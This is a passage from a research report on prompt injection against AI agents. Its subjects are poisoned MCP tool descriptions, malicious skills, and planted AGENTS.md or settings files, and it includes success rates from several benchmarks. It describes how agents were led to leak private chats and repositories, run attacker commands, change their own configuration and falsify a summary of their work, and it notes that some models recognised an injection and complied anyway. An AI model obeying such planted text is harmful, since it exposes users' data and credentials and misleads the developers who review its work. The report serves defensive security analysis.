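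The data left through the trusted WhatsApp tool. The fact tool never ran, and the two servers never contacted each other. Invariant Labs points out that sandboxing the hostile server would have made no difference, because the attack used only the text the server supplied.

Cursor still asked the user to approve the message. But the dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number instead of a contact's name, and the text appeared to say only "Hi". The user would have had to scroll right to see the stolen chats.

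The attack would still have worked if the harness had put the WhatsApp server in the top tier and the fact server in a bottom tier that had no file access, network access or permission to run code. It needed none of those privileges, only a place for the fact server in the model's context, which even the lowest tiers described earlier in the report allow. In effect, the least trusted server in the session could use the privileges of the most trusted one through the model.

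Invariant Labs reports no success rate, so its demonstration shows that the attack was possible in spring 2025 but not how often it would have worked. The researchers also leaked the user's contacts without a hostile server, by planting the instruction in a WhatsApp message that the agent would read, but they found this slightly harder. They suggest that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions. If so, a stranger can steer an agent more easily through a server the user installs than through a message sent to the user.

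### An honest server with hostile content

The GitHub case of May 2025 involved no poisoned tool, though it is often grouped with tool poisoning. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) used GitHub's own MCP server, which worked as intended. The researchers set up an account with a public code repository and several private ones. Anyone can report a problem in the public repository, and the researchers posted a report there containing instructions for AI agents.

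The user then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open reports. The agent read the planted report, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public repository. The change revealed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

A user could have avoided the WhatsApp attack by refusing the unknown server, but the GitHub attack came through a server the user had good reason to trust. Assigning that server an accurate trust tier would not have prevented the attack, and neither would pinning its description. Invariant Labs says that GitHub couldn't fix the problem by changing its server alone, and recommends restricting an agent to one repository per session. This simple information-flow rule would have stopped the leak.

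As a partial defence, GitHub (2025) announced in August 2025 that its remote MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access keys. This blocks a serious kind of theft, but the scan would probably have missed the salary and the plan to move abroad that leaked in the demonstration, because neither looks like an access key.

### Demonstrations and real victims

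The WhatsApp and GitHub cases were both demonstrations by researchers, and the GitHub one used repositories made for the purpose. Neither had reported victims.

Microsoft (2026) comes closer to reporting real attacks. Its June disclosure describes a finance team whose agent uses an approved supplier list, an Outlook connection and an outside company's server that checks bank details. The manager responsible for the service approves the outside server without a separate security review. A developer later updates the server, leaving the tool's name and the summary shown to users unchanged, but adds an instruction to its description to include a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices with each check.

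An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent uses the analyst's permissions to collect the invoices, then sends a summary of them to the outside server as an extra input. The server returns a plausible answer and passes the summary to the attacker. In this scenario, the trusted database supplies the data and the poisoned tool sends it out. A rule that checked only the trusted tools for outgoing data would miss the theft, but one that tracked private data across the session could catch it.

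Microsoft says that attackers used these techniques against a growing range of enterprise agents in 2026, but it doesn't name any affected organisation or say how many incidents there were. The finance team example illustrates the pattern. Microsoft also sells the products it recommends as defences. Its statement is reasonable evidence that attacks are happening, but not enough to estimate how common they are or how much they have cost.

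The postmark-mcp package, by contrast, was a malicious server that people could install, but its own code caused the harm, which didn't depend on influencing the model or another server's tools.

### How often models comply

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provided the first large measurement, though the models it tested are now old. Its 1,348 test cases, written with the help of language models, used 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Each case added one poisoned tool to a real server's list and paired it with an ordinary request. An attack succeeded if the model tried to use one of the server's legitimate tools for the attacker's purpose.

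Attack success rates across 20 model settings ranged from 5.1%, for Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off, to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. The average was 36.5%. The most effective attacks altered the inputs of a call the user wanted anyway, as in the WhatsApp case, and succeeded 46.7% of the time. These attacks are harder to recognise because the agent calls the right tool and only an input, such as the recipient, is wrong. Even the model that refused most often, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, explicitly refused fewer than 3% of attacks.

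These figures may understate how easily descriptions influenced the models, because Wang and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the model called the poisoned tool itself. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures they analysed. However, they recorded only the calls that models proposed and didn't execute them.

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran real tools and checked whether the attack had changed anything in the agent's workspace. It tested ten models on 2,000 cases covering 12 types of attack. Instructions added to a tool's description succeeded 20.2% of the time, compared with 40.4% across all types of attack. When a tool requested an input it didn't need, such as the name of the model in use, models supplied it in 76.5% of cases. Microsoft's finance scenario also relies on the agent supplying whatever a tool requests.

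Two studies from autumn 2026 cover newer models. The table gives results for the attacks closest to tool poisoning in each of the four studies.

| Study | Attack | Models | Average success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, August 2025 | Description turns a real server's tools to the attacker's purpose | 20 settings | 36.5% | 5.1% to 72.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, October 2025 | Instruction added to a description | 10 | 20.2% | 0% to 66.9% |
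| Birhan and colleagues, October 2026 | Description alters the user's inputs | 9 | 43.0% | 0% to 100% |
| Shaikh and Montaruli, November 2026 | 45 scenarios, mostly poisoned descriptions | 18 | 22.9% | 0.4% to 49.7% |

The wide range within each study is more informative than the averages, which don't form a trend because the studies used different attacks, models and definitions of success.

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) comes closest to testing whether tools from different trust tiers can safely share a session. Shaikh and Montaruli connected each agent to a trusted server, with tools for files and web requests, and to a hostile server. They planted a secret in the agent's files and set up a web server to record anything sent to it. They ran the 45 scenarios on 18 models in 12 configurations. Eleven configurations used popular libraries for building agents, and the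 other connected directly to a model.

Network traffic showed that text from the hostile server caused agents to misuse the trusted server's tools. Attacks succeeded in 2,113 runs. In 742 of these, the agent contacted the attacker's address, which it could do only through the trusted server's web tools. The planted secret reached that address in 255 of those 742 runs. In most of the other successful runs, the agent called one of the hostile server's own tools, which recorded the call but sent nothing out.

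Failure rates varied widely between models. Claude Fable 5 failed in 0.4% of runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1.5%, GPT-5.5 in 12.4% and Amazon Nova Pro in 49.7%. Both 2025 studies had found that more capable models were often easier to attack, because they were also better at following the attacker's instructions. That no longer holds for every developer. Anthropic's newest models in the test failed less than 2% of the time, compared with 12.5% and 14.5% for two older ones. The failure rate of Mistral's large model, however, rose from 21.6% to 43.7%.

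Low failure rates on these tests don't make a model a reliable boundary. The scenarios came from published attacks, which developers may have used in training, and the attacker didn't adapt to each model. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the prompt injection and then carried out the instruction anyway.

In *COPEX*, Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper split between models on the type of attack used in the WhatsApp case. Tool descriptions that altered the user's inputs never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 and always succeeded against Gemini 3.1, in 15 attempts each. They succeeded against GPT-5.5 two-thirds of the time, far more often than in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. The higher rate may be because a changed input is less conspicuous than an instruction to send a secret to an unknown address. Attacks in which a tool changed its behaviour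 after gaining trust succeeded 56.3% of the time on average.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), a related study of tools in web pages, compared older and newer models. The newer models resisted some misleading descriptions better, but attacks on the protocol itself still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. Better models can help with deceptive text, but they can't correct a protocol weakness that doesn't appear in their input.

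### What the libraries and the protocol leave to the harness

The software between the servers and the model did little to stop these attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli read the libraries' code and found that none checked tool descriptions before passing them to the model. Nine of the 12 configurations had overall failure rates between 23% and 26%. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it rejects a tool whose name is already in use, which blocked 14 scenarios. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because it rarely completed the outgoing calls.

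These are libraries for developers, and a finished product may add its own protections. *MCPSecBench* (2025) reports successful attacks on products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor, although the results of server-side attacks varied considerably between products.

Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings to four organisations, and all four declined to treat the problem as theirs to fix. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass on exactly what a server supplies. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen library describes MCP servers as trusted. The maintainers of the MCP development kit said that the host, meaning the harness, should protect against changed descriptions by reviewing tool calls. This is partly reasonable, because only the harness knows what the user approved. But in the WhatsApp case, Cursor presented the call for review in a dialog that hid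 the important part.

The protocol's largest revision so far followed on 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol lists its main features as a stateless core, requests that can take several round trips, header-based routing, cacheable lists, stricter authorisation and an extension framework. The listed features do not include a requirement that a harness ask for approval again when a description changes.

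Some of the changes do affect how a harness learns about tools. Under the old protocol, a client and server opened a session and could rely on what they had agreed at the start. Now each request carries its own version number, client identity and client capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Tool lists also no longer vary from one connection to another, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). This should make it harder for a server that follows the rule to show reviewers one list and users another, but a hostile server can ignore the rule, or give everyone a harmless list at first and a poisoned one later.

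Tool lists now also include an expiry time and a setting for whether different users may share a stored copy, as Model Context Protocol (2026) described before the final release. The server sets the expiry time, which indicates when the harness should fetch the list again but doesn't guarantee that the new list matches the one the user approved. A harness could compare the two versions at each refresh, but this check is optional.

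The revision also lets a server that needs to remember something between calls issue a handle, a piece of text that identifies the stored information, and the model is now responsible for passing it back with the next call. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) warns that a prompt injection could expose or replace a handle because it is a string in the conversation. A hostile server in the same session might use a poisoned description to get the model to reveal a trusted server's handle. A stolen handle would be useless if the trusted server checked who was presenting it on every request, as Kale recommends, but the harness can't make the server do so.

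### What each repair would have stopped

Invariant Labs recommends showing users everything the model sees, including full tool descriptions. In the WhatsApp case, this would not have helped at installation, because the description was harmless then. It would have helped later only if the harness had shown the new description before the agent used it and the user had read it.

A dialog that showed the full message before sending it, with the text wrapped, and warned that the number didn't belong to the intended contact would have been more useful. The user would have had a good chance to notice the theft. Like any frequent prompt, though, the dialog would become less effective with use.

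**Asking again after a change.** A harness can check whether a tool's description or input format has changed since the user approved it, much as SafeHarness does for descriptions. In the WhatsApp case, this check would have caught the change the second time the server started. If the harness had then disabled the tool until the user approved the new text, it would have stopped the attack before the agent sent anything. The decision would have been unusually easy for a user who saw the old and new versions side by side, because the description of a random-facts tool doesn't need to mention WhatsApp.

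Most changes won't be so obvious. If honest servers often reword their descriptions, users will learn to approve new versions without reading them. The comparison also can't detect a description that was malicious from the start, or a tool whose code changes while its description stays the same.

An automatic check could sort the changes first. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a simple scanner that looks for suspicious wording, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them because they mentioned another tool from the same server. For mixed tiers, a harness could flag mentions of other tools only when those tools belong to a different server. That rule would have caught the WhatsApp attack, though an attacker could evade it by writing about "messages" without naming the tool.

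Birhan and colleagues used a language model to scan tool descriptions, but it stopped few attacks of this kind. With scanning on, descriptions that altered the user's inputs still succeeded in all five attempts against Gemini 3.1 and three of five against GPT-5.5. The scanner also checked each description only when the harness first registered the tool, so it would have approved the harmless WhatsApp version and missed its replacement.

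Keeping the servers in separate contexts would have stopped the attack, even with a model that follows injected instructions and a user who approved everything. If one agent had used the fact server and another had used WhatsApp, the poisoned description would never have reached the model that could send messages. This is the only one of the three repairs that doesn't depend on somebody recognising malicious text.

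Separation is harder when a task needs both servers. If the user asks to send a friend the fact of the day, the fact agent has to pass text to the WhatsApp agent, and that text could contain an instruction. Information-flow rules could allow the text into the message but prevent it from affecting who receives it. The rules would have to treat tool descriptions as untrusted, though, and FIDES treats them as trusted.

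A harness that keeps a single context could instead lower the whole session's privileges when a user connects an untrusted server. For example, it could turn off the WhatsApp sending tool until the user disconnects the fact server and starts a new conversation. This would have stopped the demonstrated attack, but many users wouldn't accept losing the ability to send messages in exchange for a random fact. Claude Code loads most MCP tool descriptions only when the model searches for them. This is less disruptive and might have kept the poisoned text out of a conversation about messages, but it isn't a security boundary, because a search could still return the hostile tool.

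## Can a malicious skill use the agent's own privileges?

A poisoned tool description reaches the model when the harness adds it to the context. A malicious skill has a more direct route because the user installed it for the agent to follow. The agent usually already has a shell and file tools, and it often has access to the user's accounts. The model can decline to make a harmful call, and the harness can block one. In 2026, several research groups tested how often either happens, mostly by installing skills they had made malicious themselves.

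### 104 flaws in 11 harnesses

*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, published in September, reports the broadest test of harnesses. It introduces a testing system called TrustProbe and covers 11 open-source harnesses, including OpenClaw, Cline and Qwen Code. The researchers traced 1,566 paths in the harnesses' source code by which text from a skill could reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file. They then installed test skills and ran the agents.

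The researchers counted a path as flawed only if, in the test, text that appeared nowhere but in the skill reached the sensitive operation as an input, and the operation had a visible harmful effect, such as revealing a dummy secret or contacting a server they controlled. Of the 104 flaws they found, 49 let the skill's author choose a command for the agent to run, 27 disclosed files, 22 changed files, five sent network requests and one ran injected code.

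In an OpenClaw case, the user asked only that the agent use a skill and follow its instructions. OpenClaw's system prompt told the model to read the matching skill. The model treated a value from the skill's list of inputs as a command, and the shell ran it. No step checked whether text written by a stranger should determine which command ran.

The study counts each path separately, so several flaws may share a cause, and a harness with more paths has more chances to fail. The totals of 24 flaws for OpenClaw and one for Agent Zero therefore don't measure how safe each harness is.

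The main tests used each harness's most permissive non-interactive mode. Almost everything ran without a sandbox, which is realistic because none of the 11 harnesses has sandboxing on by default. All the tests used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This makes the harnesses easier to compare, but a model that refused more often might have prevented some of the attacks.

### Why approval settings failed

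The researchers could tighten the approval settings in eight of the harnesses, which together accounted for 89 of the flaws. Under the strictest usable settings, 31 of those 89 could still be exploited.

| Harness | Flaws | Still worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 24 | 22 | Policy omitted file tools (19); default command route skipped the policy (3) |
| OpenCode | 17 | 0 | |
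| Hermes Agent | 16 | 1 | File search started its own shell |
| Kimi Code CLI | 12 | 6 | Harness never loaded the user's rules |
| Qwen Code | 8 | 1 | Search started a process outside the check |
| Cline | 7 | 0 | |
| Pi Coding Agent | 3 | 1 | Policy omitted file reading |
| Mistral Vibe | 2 | 0 | |

In nine cases, the policy covered the action, but the code that carried out the action never checked the policy. Kimi Code CLI accepted rules against shell commands and file edits but didn't load them at startup, so it checked every call against an empty list. OpenClaw checked its approval settings on two of its routes for running commands, but not on the default route for local commands. The logs for these cases contain no approval request, so a user would have had no chance to refuse the action.

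In the other 22 cases, the policy worked as written but didn't cover the operation. Policies often treat reading as harmless, although a malicious skill may only need to read a password file. In this test, 14 of 20 file-disclosure flaws survived. In Hermes Agent, the rule blocked the terminal tool, but the file-search tool could still start a shell.

OpenClaw and Kimi Code CLI account for 28 of the 31 surviving flaws, so the overall survival rate of 35% is misleading. Without OpenClaw, nine of 65 flaws survived. Approval can work when the harness checks every route. The nine enforcement failures look like ordinary bugs that developers can fix.

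But the test also favored approval in one respect. With no user present, a harness rejected any permission request or left it pending, which simulated a user who refuses everything, whereas Claude Code's users approve more than nine in ten prompts. Also, only 40 of the 58 attacks that stopped working have a block recorded in the logs. The other 18 didn't recur, perhaps because the agent took a different route that time.

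### The same text as an ordinary message

The researchers also removed the header from each malicious skill and sent the rest to the agent as an ordinary user message. Only 33 of the 104 attacks worked. This is surprising at first, because a user's message normally has more authority than a file the model has opened.

The way harnesses introduce skills seems to explain this. OpenClaw lists them in a section of its system prompt marked as mandatory, and only one of the 24 attacks against it worked when sent as an ordinary message. Kimi Code CLI adds an instruction to follow the loaded skill, and one of 12 attacks worked as a message. In Pochi, where ordinary messages lead to many of the same operations, nine of 13 worked. When an attack failed, the agent had usually taken a different approach or used different inputs rather than explicitly refusing.

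The comparison probably exaggerates the effect somewhat, because all 104 attacks had already succeeded once as skills. The study doesn't report rerunning them as skills, so it's unclear how many would have succeeded again. But ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

Some harnesses let a skill expand its own permissions. Qwen Code automatically approves the tools listed in a skill's header, and the approval lasts for the session. OpenClaw has a setting that trusts any program bundled with an installed skill. According to *Beyond Maliciousness*, the Agent Skills standard treats the header's tool list as an optional set of tools to approve in advance, so the list doesn't limit the skill to those tools.

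To see whether real skills use the affected paths, the researchers ran 633 of them from marketplaces and official collections. Text from the skill travelled along an affected path in 743 of 2,963 runs (25.1%). A legitimate skill that supplies a command for the agent to run uses the same path, so the figure doesn't measure how many skills are malicious, and a harness can't close these paths without breaking many useful skills. The researchers also edited copies of 15 of the skills into complete attacks, one of which made the agent download and run a script. They chose the 15 from skills that already used an affected path, so the number isn't a success rate.

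### How often models go along with the skill

In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested whether models choose to follow malicious instructions in skills. They added such instructions to 23 skills, paired the skills with ordinary tasks to make 202 test cases, and ran the cases in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the instruction.

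In 76 cases the instruction was obviously harmful, such as encrypting the user's files for ransom. On a single attempt, the attack succeeded between 8.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. In the other 126 cases, whether the instruction was harmful depended on context. For example, a presentation skill told the agent to back up every document to an outside server, which is reasonable if the user's company runs the server but theft if an attacker does. Without guidance on this, agents complied 41.0% to 79.0% of the time.

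Some of that compliance is understandable, since the agent had no information about who ran the server. The researchers therefore added a rule to the system prompt that forbade the action, which cut average compliance across three models from 46.8% to 26.1%. When the attacker also controlled one sentence of the skill's description, which sits in the system prompt alongside the rule, compliance rose back to 43.7%. A rule permitting the action should have raised average compliance above the original 46.8%, but compliance instead fell slightly, to 43.1%, so the models didn't reliably apply either rule.

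*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without a full harness. The benchmark, released in May, has 91 tasks with a malicious skill and 50 harmless tasks. Ten of the malicious skills came from ClawHub, and the researchers made the rest by altering popular skills. They decided in advance what would count as evidence of a successful attack, such as a changed settings file, and checked the full record of each run for it. A model reviewed the less clear cases.

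| Model | Minimal tools: attacks succeeded / blocked | Full harness: attacks succeeded / blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 / 30 | 33 / 56 (Claude Code) |
| Claude Haiku | 27 / 1 | 72 / 3 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43 / 0 | 64 / 2 (Codex) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 55 / 0 | 54 / 2 (Codex) |

For three of the four models, more attacks succeeded in the full harness than with minimal tools. With minimal tools, many runs showed no sign of the attack or were inconclusive, so a low count there doesn't show that the model resisted. The full harness helped agents get further into the skill's workflow, including its malicious part. Sonnet then blocked many more attacks, while Haiku carried out most of them. Sonnet refused none of the 50 harmless tasks in Claude Code, so it wasn't simply refusing everything. In all these tests, AgentTrap replaced the harness's own system for executing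 tool calls, so the results don't measure how well Claude Code's or Codex's sandbox works. Zhuang and colleagues also tested OpenClaw, but it was too unstable with their models to give reliable results.

*MMSkillRisk* (2026) used newer models and ran three of them in both Codex and Claude Code. It tested malicious instructions in a skill's images and, for comparison, the same instructions as text. All three models complied more often in Codex when the instructions were in images, but two of the three complied more often in Claude Code when they were in text. The harness affects the risk, but these results don't show which of the two is safer. The success rate of the text attacks ranged from 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 59.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. In 36.5% of the image tests, the agent carried out the attack and also finished the user's task.

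Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) report the highest attack success rates, in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*. They disguised 471 known attack commands as routine setup steps in 2,826 skills, then asked Gemini CLI and Qwen Code to build a small web app. Across 5,629 completed runs, the attack succeeded in 95.5% to 96.1% of runs with Gemini CLI and 71.6% to 74.0% of runs with Qwen Code, depending on how the researchers resolved disputed cases. The agents explicitly recognised a threat in only 1.99% of runs.

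Yang and colleagues, however, count an attack as successful even if the agent only says it will run the command. They found independent evidence that the command ran in just one case, and they attribute this low count to a 120-second limit and a restrictive test environment. Compliance was likely because the harnesses approved every action automatically and the user told the agent to review the available skills and carry out the necessary steps without asking. The three models that judged the results put Qwen Code's success rate at 22.4%, 72.3% and 94.8%, although a human check of disputed cases supported an overall figure of about 71%.

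In about a tenth of the runs where the attack on Qwen Code failed, the agent skipped the malicious step as irrelevant to building a web app. This is useful because an agent can decline an unnecessary step even when it can't tell that the step is malicious.

### Why the rates aren't comparable

Two of these studies tested Gemini 3 Flash in Gemini CLI. The attack success rate was 62.2% for obvious attacks and 79.0% for context-dependent ones in *Skill-Inject*, and about 96% in Yang and colleagues' tests. The model and harness are nominally the same, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in the attacks, the tasks and the definition of success.

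| Study | Harmful instruction | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Schmotz and colleagues | Obvious or dependent on context | Agent carries out the instruction |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Part of a normal workflow | Run contains evidence defined in advance |
| Yang and colleagues | Command disguised as setup | Agent states that it will run the command, or runs it |
| *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* | Input to a sensitive operation | Skill's text reaches the operation and causes visible harm |

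The researchers revised test skills that had failed and tried again, so the 104 flaws show that attacks can work but not how often they do. None of the four studies estimates a user's overall risk, which also depends on how often people install malicious skills.

### Escalation or misuse?

In the strict sense, privilege escalation means gaining a permission one didn't have, as when a program running under an ordinary account obtains an administrator's rights. TrustProbe says its attacks require no escalation because "the agent's existing authority suffices". It describes the agent as a confused deputy, meaning that the agent may legitimately run commands but the skill's author influences which ones it runs.

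Other researchers define privilege escalation differently. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists it separately from confused deputies, but its definition includes using permissions that the task doesn't require. Under that definition, most of TrustProbe's attacks would count as both. Ji and colleagues likewise treat any action beyond what the request needs as escalation. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) uses "permission escalation" for a later version of a skill that requests more permissions than the original.

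*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy more narrowly, as an agent that accesses something its user isn't allowed to access. Its example is an employee who gets salary records through an agent with access to the personnel database. A skill that makes an agent read the user's own files wouldn't meet this definition. *Silent Egress* (2026) identifies a more helpful difference from the traditional problem. In Hardy's story, the compiler couldn't determine whose authority it was using, whereas an agent may correctly identify its user and still be unable to determine what that person intended. Intent is especially hard to determine with skills, because the user did ask the agent to follow the file.

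Escalation and misuse need different remedies. A harness can stop escalation by enforcing the permissions it has already set. In misuse, those permissions already allow the harmful action, so the harness has to grant fewer permissions or check what each action is for.

The 22 TrustProbe attacks that the policies didn't cover misused authority the agent still had. The nine enforcement failures are closer to escalation, since the agent did something its user had forbidden. A tiered harness would add another boundary. If a skill's tier allowed it to give instructions but not to run commands, a skill that got the agent to run one would exceed its tier, even if the user could have run the same command. The harness could enforce that limit only if it tracked which calls came from the skill.

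### What this means for the four approaches

These experiments begin after someone has installed a malicious skill, so they strengthen the case for keeping such skills out. The same studies also give reason to doubt that review can do this reliably. Before running their tasks, Zhuang and colleagues scanned the skills, and the best existing scanner flagged 50 of the 91 malicious packages. A model reviewing the skills under the team's own instructions flagged 80 and wrongly flagged two of the 50 harmless ones, but it may do worse on attacks by people outside the project. In *MMSkillRisk*, each of five scanners flagged a slightly smaller share of the compromised packages than of the clean originals.

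*Skill-Inject* also tests the assumption behind a tier that allows instructions but not scripts. Context-dependent attacks succeeded 71.8% of the time with a malicious script and 53.8% with text alone. For obvious attacks, the figures were 62.8% and 53.7%. Banning scripts, as Xu and Yan do at T2, would help, but over half of these attacks would still succeed unless the harness also restricted the model's own tools.

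A harness that judges actions one at a time needs a check that no route can bypass. The approval results are good evidence both that such a check can stop attacks and that a menu setting may not be connected to one. Yang and colleagues recommend a tiered permission model in which a person approves high-risk actions such as shell commands. That would address the automatic approval in their experiment, but not users' tendency to approve almost everything. Model training also helps, but the gap between Sonnet and Haiku is another reason not to rely on it alone.

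Basing privileges on the data works better for the presentation skill than basing them on a judgement about the skill. Sending a public brochure to the backup server does little harm, while sending a confidential contract there may do a great deal, and a reader rule can distinguish the two. Rules that depend on who chose a command would need more work, because TrustProbe found no mechanism in any of the 11 harnesses that distinguishes inputs supplied by a skill from those supplied by the user.

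Limiting skills to named powers would reduce what a successful attack can reach. TrustProbe recommends that skills declare their capabilities at installation, as they do under SkillGuard, and that harnesses check inputs and file paths at a shared point of execution. The Hermes Agent flaw shows why the limit should apply to the power itself rather than to individual tools. An operating-system rule against starting a shell would cover both the terminal and the file-search tool. If a harness confined the invoice skill's agent to the invoice folder in the same way, a file-disclosure flaw could expose the invoices but not the user's passwords.

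## Are files in the user's own folders the user's instructions?

A harness that gives a stranger's skill few privileges may still follow the same text without question if it is in the user's own folder. Harnesses usually give this trust to skills that users write for themselves and to project instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, which a harness reads when a session starts and passes to the model as standing instructions. Projects can also contain settings files, which can start programs without involving the model.

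### Why harnesses trust local files

Users have to be able to direct their own agents. Someone who types "run the tests before you save anything" at the start of every session gains no new power by writing it in a file once. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes the usual reasoning, which is that the user controls the project folder containing an AGENTS.md file and checks the file on first working there, so the agent is supposed to obey it from then on.

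Local files also let teams share a setup. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) explains that in Claude Code, anyone who copies a project gets the same project settings as everyone else working on it. A large project may have instruction files in many folders, and a harness that asked about each one would add to the prompts people already approve without much attention.

A file's location doesn't establish who wrote it. Teammates, installed packages, web pages and the agent itself can all put files in a folder that the user thinks of as their own. File ownership doesn't establish authorship either, because a script running under the user's account creates files that the user owns.

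### Which instructions take priority

Under the AGENTS.md convention, the closest file takes priority, although KernelTalks notes that harnesses implement this differently. The rule is useful when one folder in a project needs its own testing instructions, but it is poor for security because a file that came with a folder of outside code could override one that the user wrote for the whole project.

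The AGENTS.md convention grew out of Codex, and OpenAI donated it to a foundation in December 2025. Claude Code has read AGENTS.md since September 2026 if a project has no CLAUDE.md, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026). One file can therefore direct several harnesses, so users don't have to keep a copy for each, but a file planted by an attacker can also direct several harnesses.

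Claude Code's other rules mix convenience with caution. In effect, a project can override Anthropic's bundled skills but can't remove the user's approval prompts.

### What a user accepts along with a folder

The main check on project files is a prompt that asks whether the user trusts the folder. In 2025, Donenfeld and Vanunu of the security company Check Point tested what this prompt authorised in Claude Code. They added a hook to open the calculator to a project's settings. The trust dialog mentioned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". The researchers clicked yes, expecting a second prompt like the one for shell commands, but the calculator opened immediately.

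The user in this test did agree, but the wording they agreed to suggested that Claude Code would ask again before running anything. Anthropic completed its fix, a clearer warning, on 26 August 2025.

CVE-2025-59536 let a project run commands before the user could decide whether to trust it. A project can list MCP servers, which Claude Code starts by running commands from the project's files. The same project could also supply a setting that approved those servers in advance. When Donenfeld and Vanunu used both, the command ran before they could read the trust dialog. Anthropic fixed this on 22 September 2025, and project settings can no longer start a server before the user approves.

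The researchers also found a project setting that changed where Claude Code sent requests meant for Anthropic. Claude Code sent the first requests, each containing the user's API key, before the user had answered the trust prompt. With that key, an attacker could read, add or delete files that a whole team had stored with Anthropic. Since a fix in December 2025, Claude Code has made no network requests until the user trusts the folder.

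These repairs improved the prompt's wording and timing, but a user who wants the agent to follow a project's formatting rules still accepts its hooks with the same answer. The answer may also cover files added to the folder later if the harness remembers it.

Criminals have also used project files. Google Cloud describes a project named "coding-challenge" with a task file in its Cursor settings folder that led people who opened the project to download and run hidden code. Security engines failed to detect the file for several days after someone submitted it to VirusTotal. Google linked it to a threat actor it tracks.

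### Runs with nobody at the keyboard

Companies often run agents automatically, for example to review code changes proposed by outsiders, so nobody is there to answer a trust prompt. Until April 2026, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folder in these cases, and so loaded settings and environment variables from whatever project it was working on. According to Google's advisory, as quoted by The Hacker News (2026), a malicious file in the project's .gemini folder could lead to code execution.

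INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government vulnerability database, adds that the code ran on the host computer before the sandbox started, so a sandbox offered no protection. The entry rates the flaw 10, the maximum, on the newer version of the standard severity scale and 7.8 on the older one.

Google fixed the flaw in version 0.39.1. Someone now has to configure folder trust by hand before an unattended run can use it. GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) warns that this may disrupt existing workflows. The fix seems worth that risk, because under the old rule an outsider who proposed a change could also supply settings for the agent that reviewed it.

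Codex also has an unattended mode. Backslash Security, which sells protection for agents, found that in this mode Codex reads AGENTS.md before starting the user's task and never asks the user to approve individual commands. An instruction planted in that file can therefore make Codex run a command that reveals the user's credentials. The attack requires no mistake from the user beyond starting Codex in a folder that contains the file.

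### An instruction file in the downloads folder

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security reported that it had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing function-color, a known malicious package. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the customer's downloads folder, where it had started its session. According to VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026), the 13-kilobyte file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Near the end, it presented the installation as a step to complete before the user's task.

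Nobody knows how the customer's file got there. Forever Security showed that a web page can save a file in the downloads folder without a click from the user, and that the page's author can choose the file's name and contents. The customer's file could plausibly have arrived this way, but the company didn't establish that it did.

The researchers then tested the attacker's own file in Codex, inside an isolated virtual machine. Codex ran its command in more than 90% of attempts, VPNLab.io reports. Similar files also hijacked Claude Code, according to David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*. The planted instructions made the agent change its own configuration so that an attacker could run code or steal the user's login token.

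According to Forever Security, about half of its customers ran a coding agent in a downloads folder, and Claude Code alone accounted for more than 1,300 sessions there. KIberblick points out that these are the company's own figures and that it sells monitoring for agents. Its customers may not be typical, but the figures are still worrying and are good evidence that the habit isn't rare.

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys AGENTS.md is working as designed. That is true, but the companies can change the design. Operating systems already refuse to run a downloaded program until the user approves it, and a harness could likewise require approval before following a downloaded instruction file. It could also ignore instruction files in the downloads folder by default, since few people have a reason to keep standing instructions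 there. David advises users not to start agents in that folder.

### Files that one run writes and the next obeys

OpenAI has responded quite differently to two reports about planted AGENTS.md files. In one, NVIDIA's AI Red Team showed that a malicious dependency could write the file to redirect Codex and alter its summary of its work. OpenAI concluded that this didn't significantly raise the existing risk. The argument has some force, because a malicious dependency can already run code, as NVIDIA acknowledges. But it accounts less well for the altered summary, which a developer might rely on when deciding whether to accept the agent's changes.

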